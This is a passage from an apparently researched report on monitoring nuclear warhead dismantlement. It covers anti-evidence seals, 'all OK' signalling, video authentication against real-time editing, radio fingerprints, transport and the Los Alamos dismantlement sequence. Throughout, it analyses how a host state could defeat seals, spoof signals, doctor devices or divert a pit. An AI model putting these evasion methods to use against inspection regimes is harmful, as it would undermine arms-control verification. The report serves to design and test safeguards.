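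### Seals that lose a secret

Even with better procedures, an intruder has time to erase the evidence of opening a seal before the inspector returns. The Los Alamos team's anti-evidence seal instead stores a secret when someone sets it and destroys the secret when it detects an opening. The inspector checks that the secret is still there. An intruder has no evidence to erase, and even a perfect copy of the hardware won't help him because he doesn't know what secret to put in it.

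The team's Time Trap is a small battery-powered prototype with about $8 worth of parts. When someone switches it on, it picks a random key, which the inspector records. It then sits inside the container with its display blank. If light reaches its sensor, the device computes a code from the key and the current time, displays the time and code, and erases the key within microseconds.

Johnston illustrates the calculation with a simplified version. Divide the key by the time, drop the remainder, subtract 26 until the result is 26 or less, and turn that number into a letter of the alphabet. With a key of 97,216 and an opening at 10:30, the steps are:

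*97,216 ÷ 1,030 = 94.4 → 94 → 94 − 26 − 26 − 26 = 16 → P*

Suppose an intruder opens the container at 10:30 and sees the letter P. The inspector opens it at 14:45, when the same key would give O. To hide his visit, the intruder has to make the display show 14:45 and O, but the key for calculating the O no longer exists. The real device uses a more complicated formula because in this simple version 10:31 also gives P, and an intruder could guess that neighbouring times share a letter.

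The prototype displays two letters, each from a set of 13, so there are 169 possible codes and a guess succeeds about 0.6 per cent of the time. An intruder who knows the formula and has seen one code still has about 400 of the 65,535 possible keys to choose from. An even cheaper prototype, which flashes numbered lights, gives him a 4 per cent chance of guessing correctly. Longer secrets cost little more, and a four-byte secret reduces the odds of a correct guess to 1 in 4.3 billion.

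Headquarters can also use the code to check that the inspector read the seal. If it keeps the key and doesn't tell her the correct code, she can report that code only by reading the seal.

These odds apply only to guessing. The seal erases its secret only if its sensor detects the entry, so an intruder who gets past the sensor can read the secret without guessing. The prototypes can monitor magnetic fields, tilt, heat and motion as well as light, which makes undetected entry harder but gives the host more electronics to review. The Time Trap also erases its key when the battery runs low, since an attacker might drain the battery on purpose. The team acknowledges that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a failed battery from tampering, so any dead battery could cause a false reject.

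A warhead's owner may refuse to have a battery and sensors in or on the container, though mechanical versions are possible. If the host supplies the seal, it could build one that secretly keeps a copy of the key. Anti-evidence makes cheating much harder when the seal works as designed, but inspectors still need a way to verify that it does.

### Who supplies the equipment

This problem applies to every seal, camera and detector in a dismantlement plant. *A Proposed Approach for Monitoring Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Gerdes, Johnston and Doyle, 2001) argues that the host should buy and maintain the equipment as far as possible, because the host is responsible for certifying it. It says safety reviewers work best when they can follow a device from its design onwards, together with the plant that will use it. They would struggle to assess a finished foreign device in a reasonable time, and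 their security colleagues would suspect that it was built for spying.

Los Alamos tried this approach in 1999 at Pantex and at the Device Assembly Facility in Nevada, with two monitoring systems made mostly from commercial parts. The parts passed a nuclear explosive safety review. The seal used most often at Pantex was a commercial product with a transparent body and a large bar code. Nuclear plants weren't using it at the time, so the Americans could show it to Russian inspectors without revealing how they protected their own weapons, and Russia would not face a device whose weaknesses the Americans had been studying for decades.

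When the host supplies the equipment, certification is easier, but inspectors have a harder time authenticating it. Gerdes and colleagues propose authenticating the devices in layers. Before monitoring begins, inspectors would visit the plant, receive the specifications and perhaps take some components home. They would then help run the equipment for a trial period and make further checks at random times during dismantlement.

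One such check addresses both sides' worries. The host has installed a receiver that reads infrared tags, and the inspectors want to know whether it reports them accurately. The inspectors bring their own tags, with numbers the host doesn't know, in a sealed and shielded box. Later, on camera, plant staff open the box and hold the tag the inspectors specify up to the receiver. The receiver passes if the right number appears on the inspectors' screen. The host then keeps all the tags so it can examine them for spying equipment, and the inspectors get the used seal from the box.

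Tests like this are less convincing for a device that could work properly during a test but not afterwards. Johnston and Warner doubt whether an information barrier that the host builds, controls and operates can ever produce results that inspectors should believe. They say that making the results trustworthy is a much harder problem than making the device reliable or keeping it from leaking secrets, and may be impossible.

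Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, argue that seals and standard encryption don't protect monitoring data well enough, especially from physical and electronic attacks on the equipment. They propose a cipher based on a one-time pad, a random key used only once. This could make the records harder to forge, but if someone has fooled the sensor, even a perfect cipher will protect a false reading.

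### Choosing at random and keeping the rest

Two rules from the 1999 demonstrations help inspectors check equipment that the host supplies. Under "choose or keep", the host offers several supposedly identical devices. The inspectors choose one for the real container at the last moment and take home one or more of the others to examine. Under "keep the used parts", they also get some or all of the device used on the container afterward.

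Suppose the host supplies five seals and has doctored one so that it can be opened later without detection. The inspectors pick one seal at random for the container and take the other four apart in their laboratory. If their examination is reliable, the host succeeds only if they pick the doctored seal for the container, which is a one-in-five chance. Doctoring more seals would hurt the host's chances, because at least one doctored seal would always be among the four examined.

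If the host has to cheat on five containers, each with its own set of five seals, it needs the same luck every time:

*(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125, or about 0.03 per cent*

The rule therefore works best against large-scale cheating. A host that wants to divert a single warhead may find a 20 per cent chance of success tolerable or far too risky, depending on what it expects to happen if caught. Offering 20 seals instead of five would cut the chance to 5 per cent but require 19 spare seals for each container. That is affordable for wire seals but not for cameras, and Gerdes and colleagues expect the parties to negotiate limits on how often inspectors can use either rule on expensive equipment.

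Examination is rarely perfect, however. Let *d* be the probability that the laboratory recognises the doctored seal when it is among the four. If the laboratory misses it, the host has lost nothing and can try again the next time the inspectors replace the seal. With unlimited attempts, its chance of getting a doctored seal onto the container before the laboratory finds one is:

*0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × d)*

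This gives 20 per cent for a laboratory that recognises every doctored seal, 33 per cent for one that recognises half of them, and 71 per cent for one that recognises a tenth. With a poor laboratory, the random choice does little more than delay the host.

Keeping the used parts gives inspectors another chance to detect tampering, because they can examine a doctored seal even if they happened to fit it to the warhead. It also keeps used seals away from anyone who wants parts for a counterfeit. Inspectors may discover the tampering too late to save the warhead, but the host has to consider the risk of discovery when deciding whether to cheat. A host may be more willing to release plain metal or fibre seals than electronic devices that have spent months beside a weapon, since it would have to be sure that the devices had recorded nothing secret.

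The inspectors also have to choose the seal in a way the host can't predict. They then have to keep it in view until it is on the container, or the staff member who fits it can swap it for another.

Neither rule helps if the genuine design is weak. All five seals may be exactly what the host promised and pass the laboratory's examination, yet the host can open whichever one the inspectors choose. Most of the Los Alamos team's defeats were of this kind, on ordinary seals that nobody had doctored. The inspecting side therefore needs a large supply of a seal, and people who are good at breaking into things, before the two governments agree to use it.

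## Monitoring items in storage and in transit

If inspectors read a seal every six months, the host has up to six months to attack it, study the result and repair the damage. Cameras and other sensors that monitor the item between visits shorten this period. If a device reports once a second, the host must either disable it within about a second or find a way to fool its sensors.

Surveillance also gives inspectors a second record to compare with the seal. A recording in which nobody approaches the container makes an intact seal more credible, and if the seal is broken, the recording may show when it happened. If inspectors miss an attack on the seal 20 per cent of the time, the camera misses the intruder 10 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail in 2 per cent of cases. The second record adds most when no single action by the host can compromise both. Because the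 host supplies the building's electricity, it could stage a power cut to disable the camera while a technician works on the seal.

### Why silence counts as an alarm

*The “Town Crier” Approach to Monitoring* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) identifies a weakness in each of the usual ways of reporting an intrusion. An intruder can erase a seal's evidence or block an alarm. Headquarters could instead check the device's status at intervals, but the intruder may finish between checks, and the host has to accept a foreign data line into its bunker. If the device transmits all its sensor readings continuously, the host will worry that the cameras will record something secret or that the equipment hides other information in the stream.

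The Los Alamos team reversed the usual alarm so that it sends a short "all OK" message every second for as long as its sensors detect nothing. Blocking the message therefore raises the alarm. The team modeled this on the town crier, who called out each hour that all was well, so the town would notice his silence if invaders overpowered him.

An intruder must also be unable to imitate the message. The inspectors therefore load a one-time pad, here a long list of random values, into the device and keep a copy. Each second the device sends the next unused value, much as the electronic tag with its list of secret numbers does. With one byte a second there are 256 possible values. A forger who guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of surviving the first second, and about 1 in 10²⁴ of surviving ten. A year's list takes up little space:

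*60 × 60 × 24 × 365 seconds × 1 byte = 31,536,000 bytes, or about 31.5 megabytes*

The drawback is that the message has to get through every second. A gap longer than an attack would take has to count as an intrusion, even if bad weather caused it. Johnston and colleagues suggest sending the same message over several channels, such as a cable, a radio and a flashing light, so that only one has to work.

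### The magazine at Pantex

Los Alamos demonstrated this idea at Pantex in November 1999 as the Magazine Transparency System. A magazine is a storage bunker for weapons or their parts. In the procedure Gerdes and colleagues describe, inspectors would search the magazine for hidden entrances and undeclared nuclear material. They would choose at random among the devices the host offers and watch the host's staff install them. They would then load their secret list into a notebook computer inside the magazine, after which the host would move the containers in and the doors would close.

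A low-light camera monitors the scene under infrared lamps, and a barcode reader records the seal on each container as it enters or leaves. Each container lies under a blanket with a radio tag and two to eight strong permanent magnets pointing in random directions. The tag draws its power from the tag reader's signal, so the containers carry no batteries, which removes one concern for safety reviewers.

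A magnetometer measures the combined field of all the magnets and can resolve a change of 1 nanotesla, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the Earth's magnetic field. It can detect a magnet turning by a tenth of a degree or shifting by a few millimetres, and it detects changes up to about 20 metres away. The host can also put magnets on the doors, so that opening a door disturbs the field.

The notebook computer analyses all these readings. If it detects movement or an unannounced entry, it skips ahead in the secret list, and the values it sends no longer match the inspectors' copy. It also saves the pictures and readings from the event. The inspectors know within a second that something has happened, but they can't find out what until the magazine is opened, when they immediately take possession of the computer.

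Gerdes and colleagues acknowledge one remaining attack, in which an intruder who hasn't fooled the sensors has one second to reach the computer, extract the list, block the genuine signal and start sending his own. That would be hard for an outsider, but the host supplied the computer and could have hidden a transmitter inside it. The transmitter could send the list out of the magazine weeks before anyone touched a warhead, and the one-second limit would no longer matter. Choosing the computer at random and examining it after use reduces this risk only if the inspectors' laboratory can recognise a machine that has been tampered with.

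Another weakness is that the magnets and the radio tag are both in the blanket, so they show whether the blanket has moved, not whether the warhead has. If the host could slide a container out from under its blanket without shifting the magnets by more than a few millimetres, only the camera would detect it. Fastening the blanket to the container with a seal would make this harder.

### Is the picture live, and is it from the right place?

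A host could show inspectors an old recording or live pictures from a copy of the room. Gerdes and colleagues proposed tests for both and used them with the cameras in the plant's working areas.

To check that a video feed is live, inspectors stop work without warning and ask an employee to do something in front of the camera, such as wave the left hand, hold a card at a certain angle or shine a torch on the scene. An old recording is unlikely to contain the right action. Inspectors can also ask staff to turn one of two neighbouring cameras, so that a forger would have to produce two matching views of the same space.

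To check the location, inspectors ask staff to spray a small spot of paint on a wall, the floor or a container in view of the camera. Soon afterwards they enter the room, confirm that the paint is fresh and compare the spot with the picture. Spray paint has blurred edges that are hard to reproduce quickly. Chipping a piece out of a concrete wall works even better.

Signal timing can show roughly how far away the camera is, without help from the host's staff. The inspectors send their own unpredictable video signal to a small screen in the room. A curved mirror puts the screen in a corner of the camera's view, so the inspectors see their own signal come back. Since no signal travels faster than light:

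*greatest possible distance = ½ × speed of light × (measured delay − delay in the equipment)*

If 20 microseconds remain after subtracting the equipment's delay, the camera is at most 3 kilometres away. The host can add delay but can't make the signal arrive early. The inspectors have to be close by and know the equipment's delay precisely. The delay is harder to determine with a digital camera that assembles a whole frame before sending it. At 30 frames a second, an uncertainty of one frame corresponds to 5,000 kilometres, so inspectors would need a separate fast light sensor or a camera with a precisely known delay.

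A sealed magazine has no staff inside to wave or paint, so inspectors can hold a magnet within 10 metres of the outside wall and see whether the "all OK" signal shifts. The host's staff don't know the magnet's strength or direction beforehand.

### What live video editing changes

The 1999 tests assumed that video was hard to fake as it was being filmed. Gerdes and colleagues argued that a forger could hardly match the lighting, shadows and edges of two scenes in real time, "at least with current technology". They expected a frame-by-frame examination to reveal where the scenes had been joined.

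Software can now alter video as it arrives. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SANA-Streaming*, edited video of 1,280 by 704 pixels at 24 frames a second on one consumer graphics card. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *JoyAI-Video-Edit*, reached about 30 frames a second with a larger model on a data-centre chip, and published their code. *StreamErase* (Dong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what a cheating host would need, because it removes a chosen object from a video stream, along with its shadows and reflections, at 26 frames a second with a delay of 0.87 seconds.

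A host could use such a tool to erase a technician moving a container from the picture, while another employee in the same room waves his left hand at the inspectors' request. The wave is real, but the inspectors would learn only that this part of the picture is live. A fresh spot of paint has the same limitation unless it is on the object that the host wants to hide.

Requests for gestures still have some value. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested them on video calls, in some of which software replaced the caller's face. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions. The complete system missed 2 of the 72 fakes and wrongly rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. Given one fake and one genuine session, the detector rated the fake as more suspicious 88 per cent of the time when the caller sat still and 99 per cent during the gestures.

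However, asking callers to cover part of their face made detection worse against one of the two tools, which had a feature for handling hands in front of the face. The trial was small and concerned faces, so its percentages are weak evidence about containers in a bunker. It still suggests that inspectors should test their requests against current software instead of relying on intuition.

Delay is another possible clue. In the same trial, callers with false faces typically took about a second longer to complete a gesture. But inspectors can't count on a visible lag. The model in *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates video that responds to a new command in 36 milliseconds, which is less than people usually notice.

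For the timing test, 36 milliseconds is still very long, 1,800 times the 20 microseconds in the example above. The test therefore still works, but only for the part of the picture that contains the inspectors' signal. A host could relay the corner showing the mirror unaltered and change the rest of the picture.

Spreading the signal over the whole scene would close this gap. *Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes adding faint, noise-like variations to the lamps that light a scene. According to TechRadar's *These scientists have a unique way of tackling video deepfakes*, the code carries a rough, time-stamped version of the scene, and altered areas don't match it. In a warhead store, the inspectors could choose the code, but the host could put a light sensor near the lamp, read the code and try to add it to the false picture. The host would have to do this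 within the time limit, so inspectors would want to combine coded light with precise timing.

Mains lighting already carries a natural code, because lamps flicker at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, which drifts slightly. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) explains that an examiner can date a recording by comparing its flicker with a log of the grid's frequency. This helps detect old recordings presented as live. It doesn't help much with location, because the whole grid shares the same drift and a short clip is an unreliable guide even to the region. It also might not expose edits to live footage, because that footage already has the right flicker.

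None of the three editing papers tested whether a trained examiner could find the changes in a recording, so frame-by-frame analysis may still detect them. But the claim that real-time forgery is too difficult to attempt no longer holds. Inspectors should treat video as one record among several and prefer challenges that don't rely on video images, such as the magnet outside the wall.

### A room that answers questions

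Radio waves can monitor a room without a camera. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) placed two antennas in a steel shipping container with empty drums. One antenna transmitted radio waves, which bounced off the walls and drums before reaching the other. The signal's strength at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz gave a fingerprint of the container.

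A fixed fingerprint would be easy to record and send again. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves*, Tobisch compares such a replay to putting a photo in front of a surveillance camera. The team therefore added 20 small motorised aluminium mirrors. Each combination of mirror angles changes the path of the radio waves and produces a different fingerprint.

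Inspectors visit once to install the equipment. Before they leave, they set the mirrors to many random combinations and record the fingerprint of each in a secret list. Later they send the host one combination at a time, perhaps once a minute, and the host has to measure and return the fingerprint promptly. If the returned fingerprint is close enough to the recorded one, the inspectors accept it and delete that entry. They can also send combinations that aren't on the list. They can't check the responses to these, but the host doesn't know which combinations are on the list.

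One measurement takes about 0.4 seconds. To ask one genuine question a minute for a year, inspectors would need to record 525,600 entries, which would take about 58 hours. If they still ask one question a minute but only one in ten is genuine, six hours of recording is enough.

Over four weeks, repeated measurements of the same combination differed much less than measurements of different combinations. Moving a drum by about 1 millimetre changed the fingerprint by more than the normal variation, and moving it 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it. This sensitivity is useful against theft but inconvenient for the owner, since a routine stocktaking that nudged one container could invalidate the whole list and require another visit.

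The host would struggle to answer without the original room. It can't measure every combination of mirror positions in advance. Each of the 20 mirrors has about eight positions that the equipment can reliably tell apart, which gives 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. At 0.4 seconds each, measuring them all would take around 15 billion years. The team also considered it impractical to build a physical copy of the room or fully simulate it. They estimated that a simulation would be a thousand times larger than the largest that supercomputers could run.

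Machine learning is a more serious threat because a model can learn to predict fingerprints from a small share of the combinations. The team's best neural network, trained on about a million measurements, failed against 16 or more mirrors. Extending the trend, the team estimated that the network would need 3 million measurements for 16 mirrors, which take two weeks to collect, and 11 million for 20 mirrors, which take eight weeks.

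Eight weeks is much shorter than the two years a warhead might wait in storage. The equipment is in the host's building and is idle for more than 99 per cent of each minute, so the host could collect its own training data between questions. It could then remove a warhead and use the model to answer. More mirrors would delay this. The two estimates imply that the number of measurements needed grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of mirrors, in which case about 31 mirrors would be needed to delay the host for two years. That figure is a long extrapolation and leaves no margin for better learning methods.

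The scheme also depends on keeping the list secret from the host, although the inspectors compile it in the host's own building. A hidden sensor that recorded the mirrors' movements and the radio signal during the visit would capture the whole list. The team tested the scheme on only one small container, indoors and with nothing valuable in it, and nobody from outside tried to defeat it. A related method that protects electronic devices faces difficulties from manipulated signals, background noise and limits on the use of radio bandwidth, according to *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025).

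### On the road

Once a warhead leaves its storage magazine, the sensors there can no longer monitor it. Rhoades and DeLand therefore treat transport monitoring as a separate part of the chain of custody, with its own equipment and a handover at each end of the trip.

In transit, a sealed vehicle provides some of the protection that the storage room did. Inspectors seal the container, watch the crew load it, and then seal the cargo doors. At the destination they check the door seals first and then the container. To reach the warhead on the way, someone would have to get past the door seals or cut through the vehicle's floor or wall, and then defeat the container's seal.

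Los Alamos mounted a small camera on the container to monitor moves inside a plant. The camera filmed only the tag, the seal and a little of the container's surface, so it showed nothing of the plant. It transmitted throughout the forklift ride, and the inspectors' computer raised an alarm if the picture changed noticeably or the container arrived late. Gerdes and colleagues thought such close-up filming could greatly improve security, but they had not tested this thoroughly.

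The permitted arrival window limits what the host can do on the way. If a forklift needs six minutes and the parties allow ten, four minutes are unaccounted for. That is probably too short to exchange a warhead but ample for many of the seal attacks in the previous section. The window has to be much wider on a public road. With a two-hour allowance for traffic, a lorry travelling at 80 kilometres an hour could make a 160-kilometre detour, or stop in a shed for two hours, and still arrive on time. A convoy that varies its timetable to avoid ambush needs an even wider window.

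Civilian GPS could track a lorry during the missing hours, but it is poor evidence against a host. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a cheap jammer can drown them out. They also follow a published format and carry no proof of origin, so a transmitter can imitate them and make the receiver report a route that the lorry never took. The host can do this more easily than a thief, who would have to keep the transmitter close to a moving lorry instead of bolting it next to the aerial. A motion sensor like the one in the buddy tag could provide an independent record of stops and turns, but only if the host has not tampered with it.

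The host wants to keep the route secret because anyone who knows where a warhead convoy is could attack it, and past routes help to predict future ones. The host will therefore resist sending the convoy's position to inspectors during the journey, and may refuse to hand over the route afterwards. Inspectors can manage without a full record of the route, since they mainly need to know that nobody opened the vehicle and that it arrived within the time window.

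The "all OK" signal suits transit because the message doesn't include the vehicle's location. The transmission itself could still reveal where the vehicle is, but Johnston and colleagues argue that one byte a second is easy to hide among ordinary communications, whereas continuous video would attract attention. The device can also transmit nothing and work like an anti-evidence seal, with inspectors checking its secret number only when the lorry arrives. This spares the host any transmission on the road, but the inspectors lose the immediate warning of tampering.

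The team built a prototype in a salvaged 1989 delivery lorry, using two notebook computers and sensors that included school science equipment. The cargo was an empty container of a type used for plutonium pits. In 171 hours (616,322 seconds) of monitoring, one "all OK" signal failed to arrive and there were no false alarms. The prototype detected all 16 entries in these trials and another 30 in shorter ones.

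Most of this evidence comes from a parked lorry. The prototype spent only 3.2 hours on the road, with the receiver following in a car because the radio had a range of no more than 50 metres. Magnetometers, microphones and some other sensors worked when the lorry was parked but became unreliable when it moved, mainly because of its worn suspension. Every intruder entered through the rear door or from the driver's compartment, and nobody cut through the floor or tried to deceive a sensor. The trial therefore shows that the device can detect a careless thief, but not how well it would work against a state.

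Even the single lost signal matters, because a missing signal triggers an alarm. At the same rate, a lorry or magazine would lose about 50 signals a year. The inspectors could ignore one-second gaps, but an attacker would then have almost two seconds to take over the signal. Sending each byte many times within its second, as the team suggested, would probably work better.

Loading and unloading are hard to monitor whichever device the parties choose. During loading, neither the magazine's signal nor the lorry's is useful from when the magazine's doors open until the lorry's doors close. While a forklift moves the container between them, the inspectors have to keep it in sight or rely on its seal. Gerdes and colleagues listed these handovers among the problems they had not yet solved.

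## Taking a warhead through the dismantlement cell

At the door of the dismantlement cell, somebody has to cut off the seal that has protected the warhead since the inspectors last measured it. From then until the parts are in new sealed containers, no tag or seal ties them to the warhead, and the inspectors can't watch.

The inspectors can still monitor the room. If the cell held no nuclear material beforehand and has only one door, which the inspectors have watched ever since, any nuclear material from the warhead must either still be inside or have left through that door. The chain of custody now depends on tracking the room instead of the warhead, so it is only as reliable as the inspectors' knowledge of the room.

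MacArthur, Hauck and Smith (2013), in *Confirmation of Nuclear Treaty Limited Items*, drew dismantlement as a black box on their flow chart because they expected the host to keep the details secret. They considered custody harder to maintain during dismantlement than in storage or transport.

### The Los Alamos sequence

In its 1999 demonstrations in Nevada and at Pantex, Los Alamos also showed an Integrated Facility Monitoring System, which tracks what goes into and out of the cell. Gerdes and colleagues describe its use in 17 steps.

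The inspectors spend most of their time at a monitoring station outside the plant. Software there stores video only when something moves and compares the incoming signals with the agreed procedure. It alerts the inspectors if a container takes too long to move between two rooms, if the inventory doesn't add up, or if staff have fitted a seal incorrectly.

In step 1, the host switches on a box of sensors outside each cell it will use. The box holds two pinhole cameras and two receivers for infrared tags, and it sends live pictures of the doorway until step 17, a few days to a few weeks later. In step 2, the inspectors go in and sweep the cell for hidden doors and undeclared nuclear material. Because the cameras are already running, they record the inspectors walking in. If the inspectors later suspect that someone has altered the video, they can compare it with this footage, which shows an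 event they witnessed.

Step 3 is warhead confirmation, which uses separate equipment. In step 4, plant staff attach a seal and an infrared tag to the container, both selected by the inspectors under the "choose or keep" rule. The inspectors watch closely through a camera on a trolley and can have the work repeated if they are not satisfied. The staff then turn on the small camera mounted on the container (step 5), and a forklift carries the container to the declared cell within an agreed time (step 6). The box at the door detects the container's arrival through a change in the picture and a reading of the tag (step 7).

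Staff now remove everything attached earlier. They cut the seal in view of the trolley and doorway cameras, and the inspectors may ask for the used parts (step 8). At any point in steps 4 to 8, the inspectors can call for live checks of the video, up to a limit in the treaty (step 9). The container then goes into the cell, the doors close, and no pictures come from inside (step 10).

The doors must reopen within an agreed time. One or more containers come out, and the host declares which hold items covered by the treaty and which hold other components. The inspectors have a quota of challenges, each of which lets them measure the radiation from a container declared to hold other components (step 11). Only the containers declared to hold treaty items get a new seal, tag and camera (step 12). These containers go to the next cell, again within a time limit (step 13), and the cycle repeats until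 the technicians have finished with the warhead (step 14). The storage monitoring system then takes over (step 15).

The inspectors return to sweep the cell when the plant has dismantled enough warheads for the current phase (step 16), not after every warhead. The host then turns off the equipment and can use the cells for its own weapons (step 17).

### One warhead and three containers

Suppose a confirmed warhead goes into the cell and three containers come out. The host declares that container A holds the pit, B the explosive and C the other parts. The pit is the only nuclear part in this simplified warhead, and the final sweep of the cell finds nothing. If both sweeps were thorough and the cameras worked and were not tampered with, the pit's plutonium must be in A, B or C. The first sweep should also have ruled out an old pit planted in the cell.

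The inspectors don't yet know which container the plutonium is in. The host could put the pit in C and steel in A, and the inspectors would seal the steel and follow it into storage. The 17 steps don't include measuring any container that the host declares to hold a treaty item, so the inspectors would have to challenge C to discover the switch. The Nevada version had Geiger counters at the doorway, which might have detected the pit, but the Pantex version had no radiation sensors.

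If the quota lets inspectors challenge one in four of the containers declared non-nuclear, chosen at random, a single attempt fails 25 per cent of the time. A host that tries the same trick with ten warheads is much less likely to get away with it every time:

*0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06*

As with random checks in a storage room, a single diversion is the hardest to catch. Gerdes and colleagues point to a further deterrent, which is that a host that hides nuclear parts in a challenged container may also reveal secrets about their design if the treaty allows sophisticated detectors for challenges.

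The host could also leave the warhead whole, move it to a new container and declare it to be the pit. A simple test for plutonium would not expose this. The inspectors would have to notice that the container was suspiciously large or heavy, or test it for explosive.

If the inspectors leave the final sweep until the end of a phase, ten warheads may have gone through the cell before they find a pit behind a panel. They would then know that the host had cheated but not which warhead the pit came from. The host would also have had days or weeks to look for a way to get the pit out.

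### Measuring what comes out

MacArthur and colleagues argue that to confirm dismantlement, inspectors must establish that the container declared to hold nuclear material does hold it and contains no explosive, and that no nuclear material is in the other containers or left in the cell.

These checks cover the tricks in the example: the lump of steel contains no nuclear material, the intact warhead still contains explosive, and a pit in container C or behind a panel is nuclear material in the wrong place. Inspectors could in principle track the explosive instead, but MacArthur and colleagues consider it very difficult to confirm that no explosive remains elsewhere.

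A portal monitor has radiation detectors on either side of a passage and checks people and objects leaving the area for nuclear material. According to Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the monitor used in that rehearsal had two columns of neutron and gamma detectors and could detect 50 grams of plutonium without significant shielding. Anyone carrying out 4 kilograms of unshielded plutonium in amounts too small to detect would need more than 80 trips.

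Shielding makes smuggling easier, but using gamma and neutron detectors together helps. Lead blocks gamma rays well but lets many neutrons through, while hydrogen-rich materials are better at stopping neutrons. A smuggler therefore needs a bulkier package to hide plutonium from both detectors. Highly enriched uranium is harder to detect because it emits few neutrons and its gamma rays are fairly easy to shield.

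Inspectors can also treat heavy shielding as suspicious in itself. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reported an experiment at Menzingen in which measurements confirmed that an empty container held neither nuclear material nor significant shielding. A container with depleted uranium produced an anomaly. The experiment concerned the removal of weapons from their delivery systems, but inspectors could use similar measurements on a container declared to hold non-nuclear parts.

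### Why the parts don't match the warhead

Dismantlement changes the radiation that reaches the detector, which makes it difficult to simply compare measurements of the warhead beforehand with measurements of its parts afterwards. The explosive no longer surrounds and shields the nuclear material, and the packaging is different. If several nuclear parts leave in separate containers, no single container will reproduce the warhead's original signature. MacArthur and colleagues therefore suggest that comparisons with a template may work best before dismantlement.

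Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, show how much difference the explosive can make. Their method sends slow neutrons through an object and records which energies it absorbs. The pattern depends on the isotopes in the object and on its shape. In HMX, a common military explosive, these neutrons travel an average of about 1.8 centimetres before they collide with something. A public estimate for one Soviet design puts the explosive at about 6.5 centimetres thick, and the beam has to cross it on both sides of the pit:

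*e^(2 × 6.5 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 1,400*

Engel and Danagoulian put the reduction at a factor of about 1,000. Measuring an assembled warhead would therefore require a much stronger neutron source or much more time, so they designed the test for a pit that technicians have already removed from the warhead.

Researchers tested the method on molybdenum and tungsten, which stood in for two isotopes of plutonium. In measurements of about five minutes each, it rejected cylinders with the wrong proportions of the two metals. It also detected a fake, a box built to look exactly like the genuine cylinder from the front. The box passed when it faced the beam but failed when they turned it by 45 or 90 degrees.

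With this method, inspectors compare each pit with one from a reference weapon, which they pick at random during an unannounced visit to a missile base. An old pit of the same design would also match, so inspectors still need custody of the room to establish that the pit came from the warhead that went in. They need the same controls when the reference weapon is dismantled to obtain its pit.

MacArthur and colleagues would ideally measure each item when it enters the monitoring regime, just before dismantlement, and again afterwards. If inspectors waited until after dismantlement to confirm that the item was a warhead, they could avoid relying on an older measurement. But the link between the parts and the warhead originally declared would still depend on the black box.

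### Three rehearsals

Rehearsals have tested parts of this procedure with real buildings and people. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes Field Test 34 (FT-34), which the United States ran in its own weapons plants in 1967. Britain and Norway swapped roles for an exercise in June 2009, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state and Britain supplying the inspectors.

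France and Germany organised the Nuclear Disarmament Verification (NuDiVe) exercises at the Jülich research centre in Germany. In the first, in September 2019, participants from 11 countries practised the checks immediately before and after a notional dismantlement, according to Kegler, Kirchner and colleagues. A second followed in April 2022. It was planned for seven inspectors and seven hosts, according to Universität Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022).

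| | FT-34, 1967 | UK-Norway, 2009 | NuDiVe, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Four working American plants | Mock-up weapons laboratory in Norway | Radiation protection area at Jülich |
| Items | 40 real and 32 fake weapons | One mock bomb with a cobalt-60 source | One mock warhead with californium and barium sources |
| Inspectors | 26, in teams of two or four | British team | Seven planned |
| Time | 13 weeks for the main exercise | About a week | Five days, including training |
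| Custody result | Weights before and after differed by up to 3 per cent | Inspectors judged the chain unbroken | Inspectors could not rule out diversion |

Only FT-34 used real weapons. At Jülich, the scenario assumed that the host had already removed the explosive, because the building was unsuitable for handling it. The teams therefore didn't practise separating the explosive from the nuclear material.

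### Securing the room

The inspectors in Norway followed much the same logic as the Los Alamos sequence. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010), they swept the rooms with gamma and neutron detectors and immediately put seals on the inside. They then monitored all people, equipment and containers going in or out, except sealed containers declared to hold the bomb or its components. They swept the rooms again at the end.

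Dismantling the mock bomb took several days. The part the inspectors were tracking went into a different sealed container at each agreed stage and spent each night in a secured store. At each stage, an information barrier had to show a green light for the container declared to hold the nuclear part. Any other container could leave only after ordinary detectors found no radiation from it. The information barrier gave the expected result all four times the inspectors used it.

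The host supplied the seals, so the inspectors added their own identifier, a patch of adhesive containing ordinary glitter. They photographed each patch and later flicked back and forth between the old and new pictures on a screen so that any difference would stand out. This comparison worked very well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and others were in places where the inspectors struggled to take a good picture. The inspectors also never managed to seal the vehicles to their satisfaction.

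There were also a great many seals to fit and check. The inspectors later said that they had rushed into the work and should first have thought about how the host might cheat. At Jülich, too, the evaluators criticised the time spent on adhesive seals, as they had in 2019, and thought the inspectors had used too many without a proper strategy.

The inspectors in Norway also had difficulty with tools that the host had covered with shrouds to protect secrets. They couldn't seal the tools because technicians needed them during dismantlement, and a shroud could hide a shielded radiation source or a container for smuggling material out.

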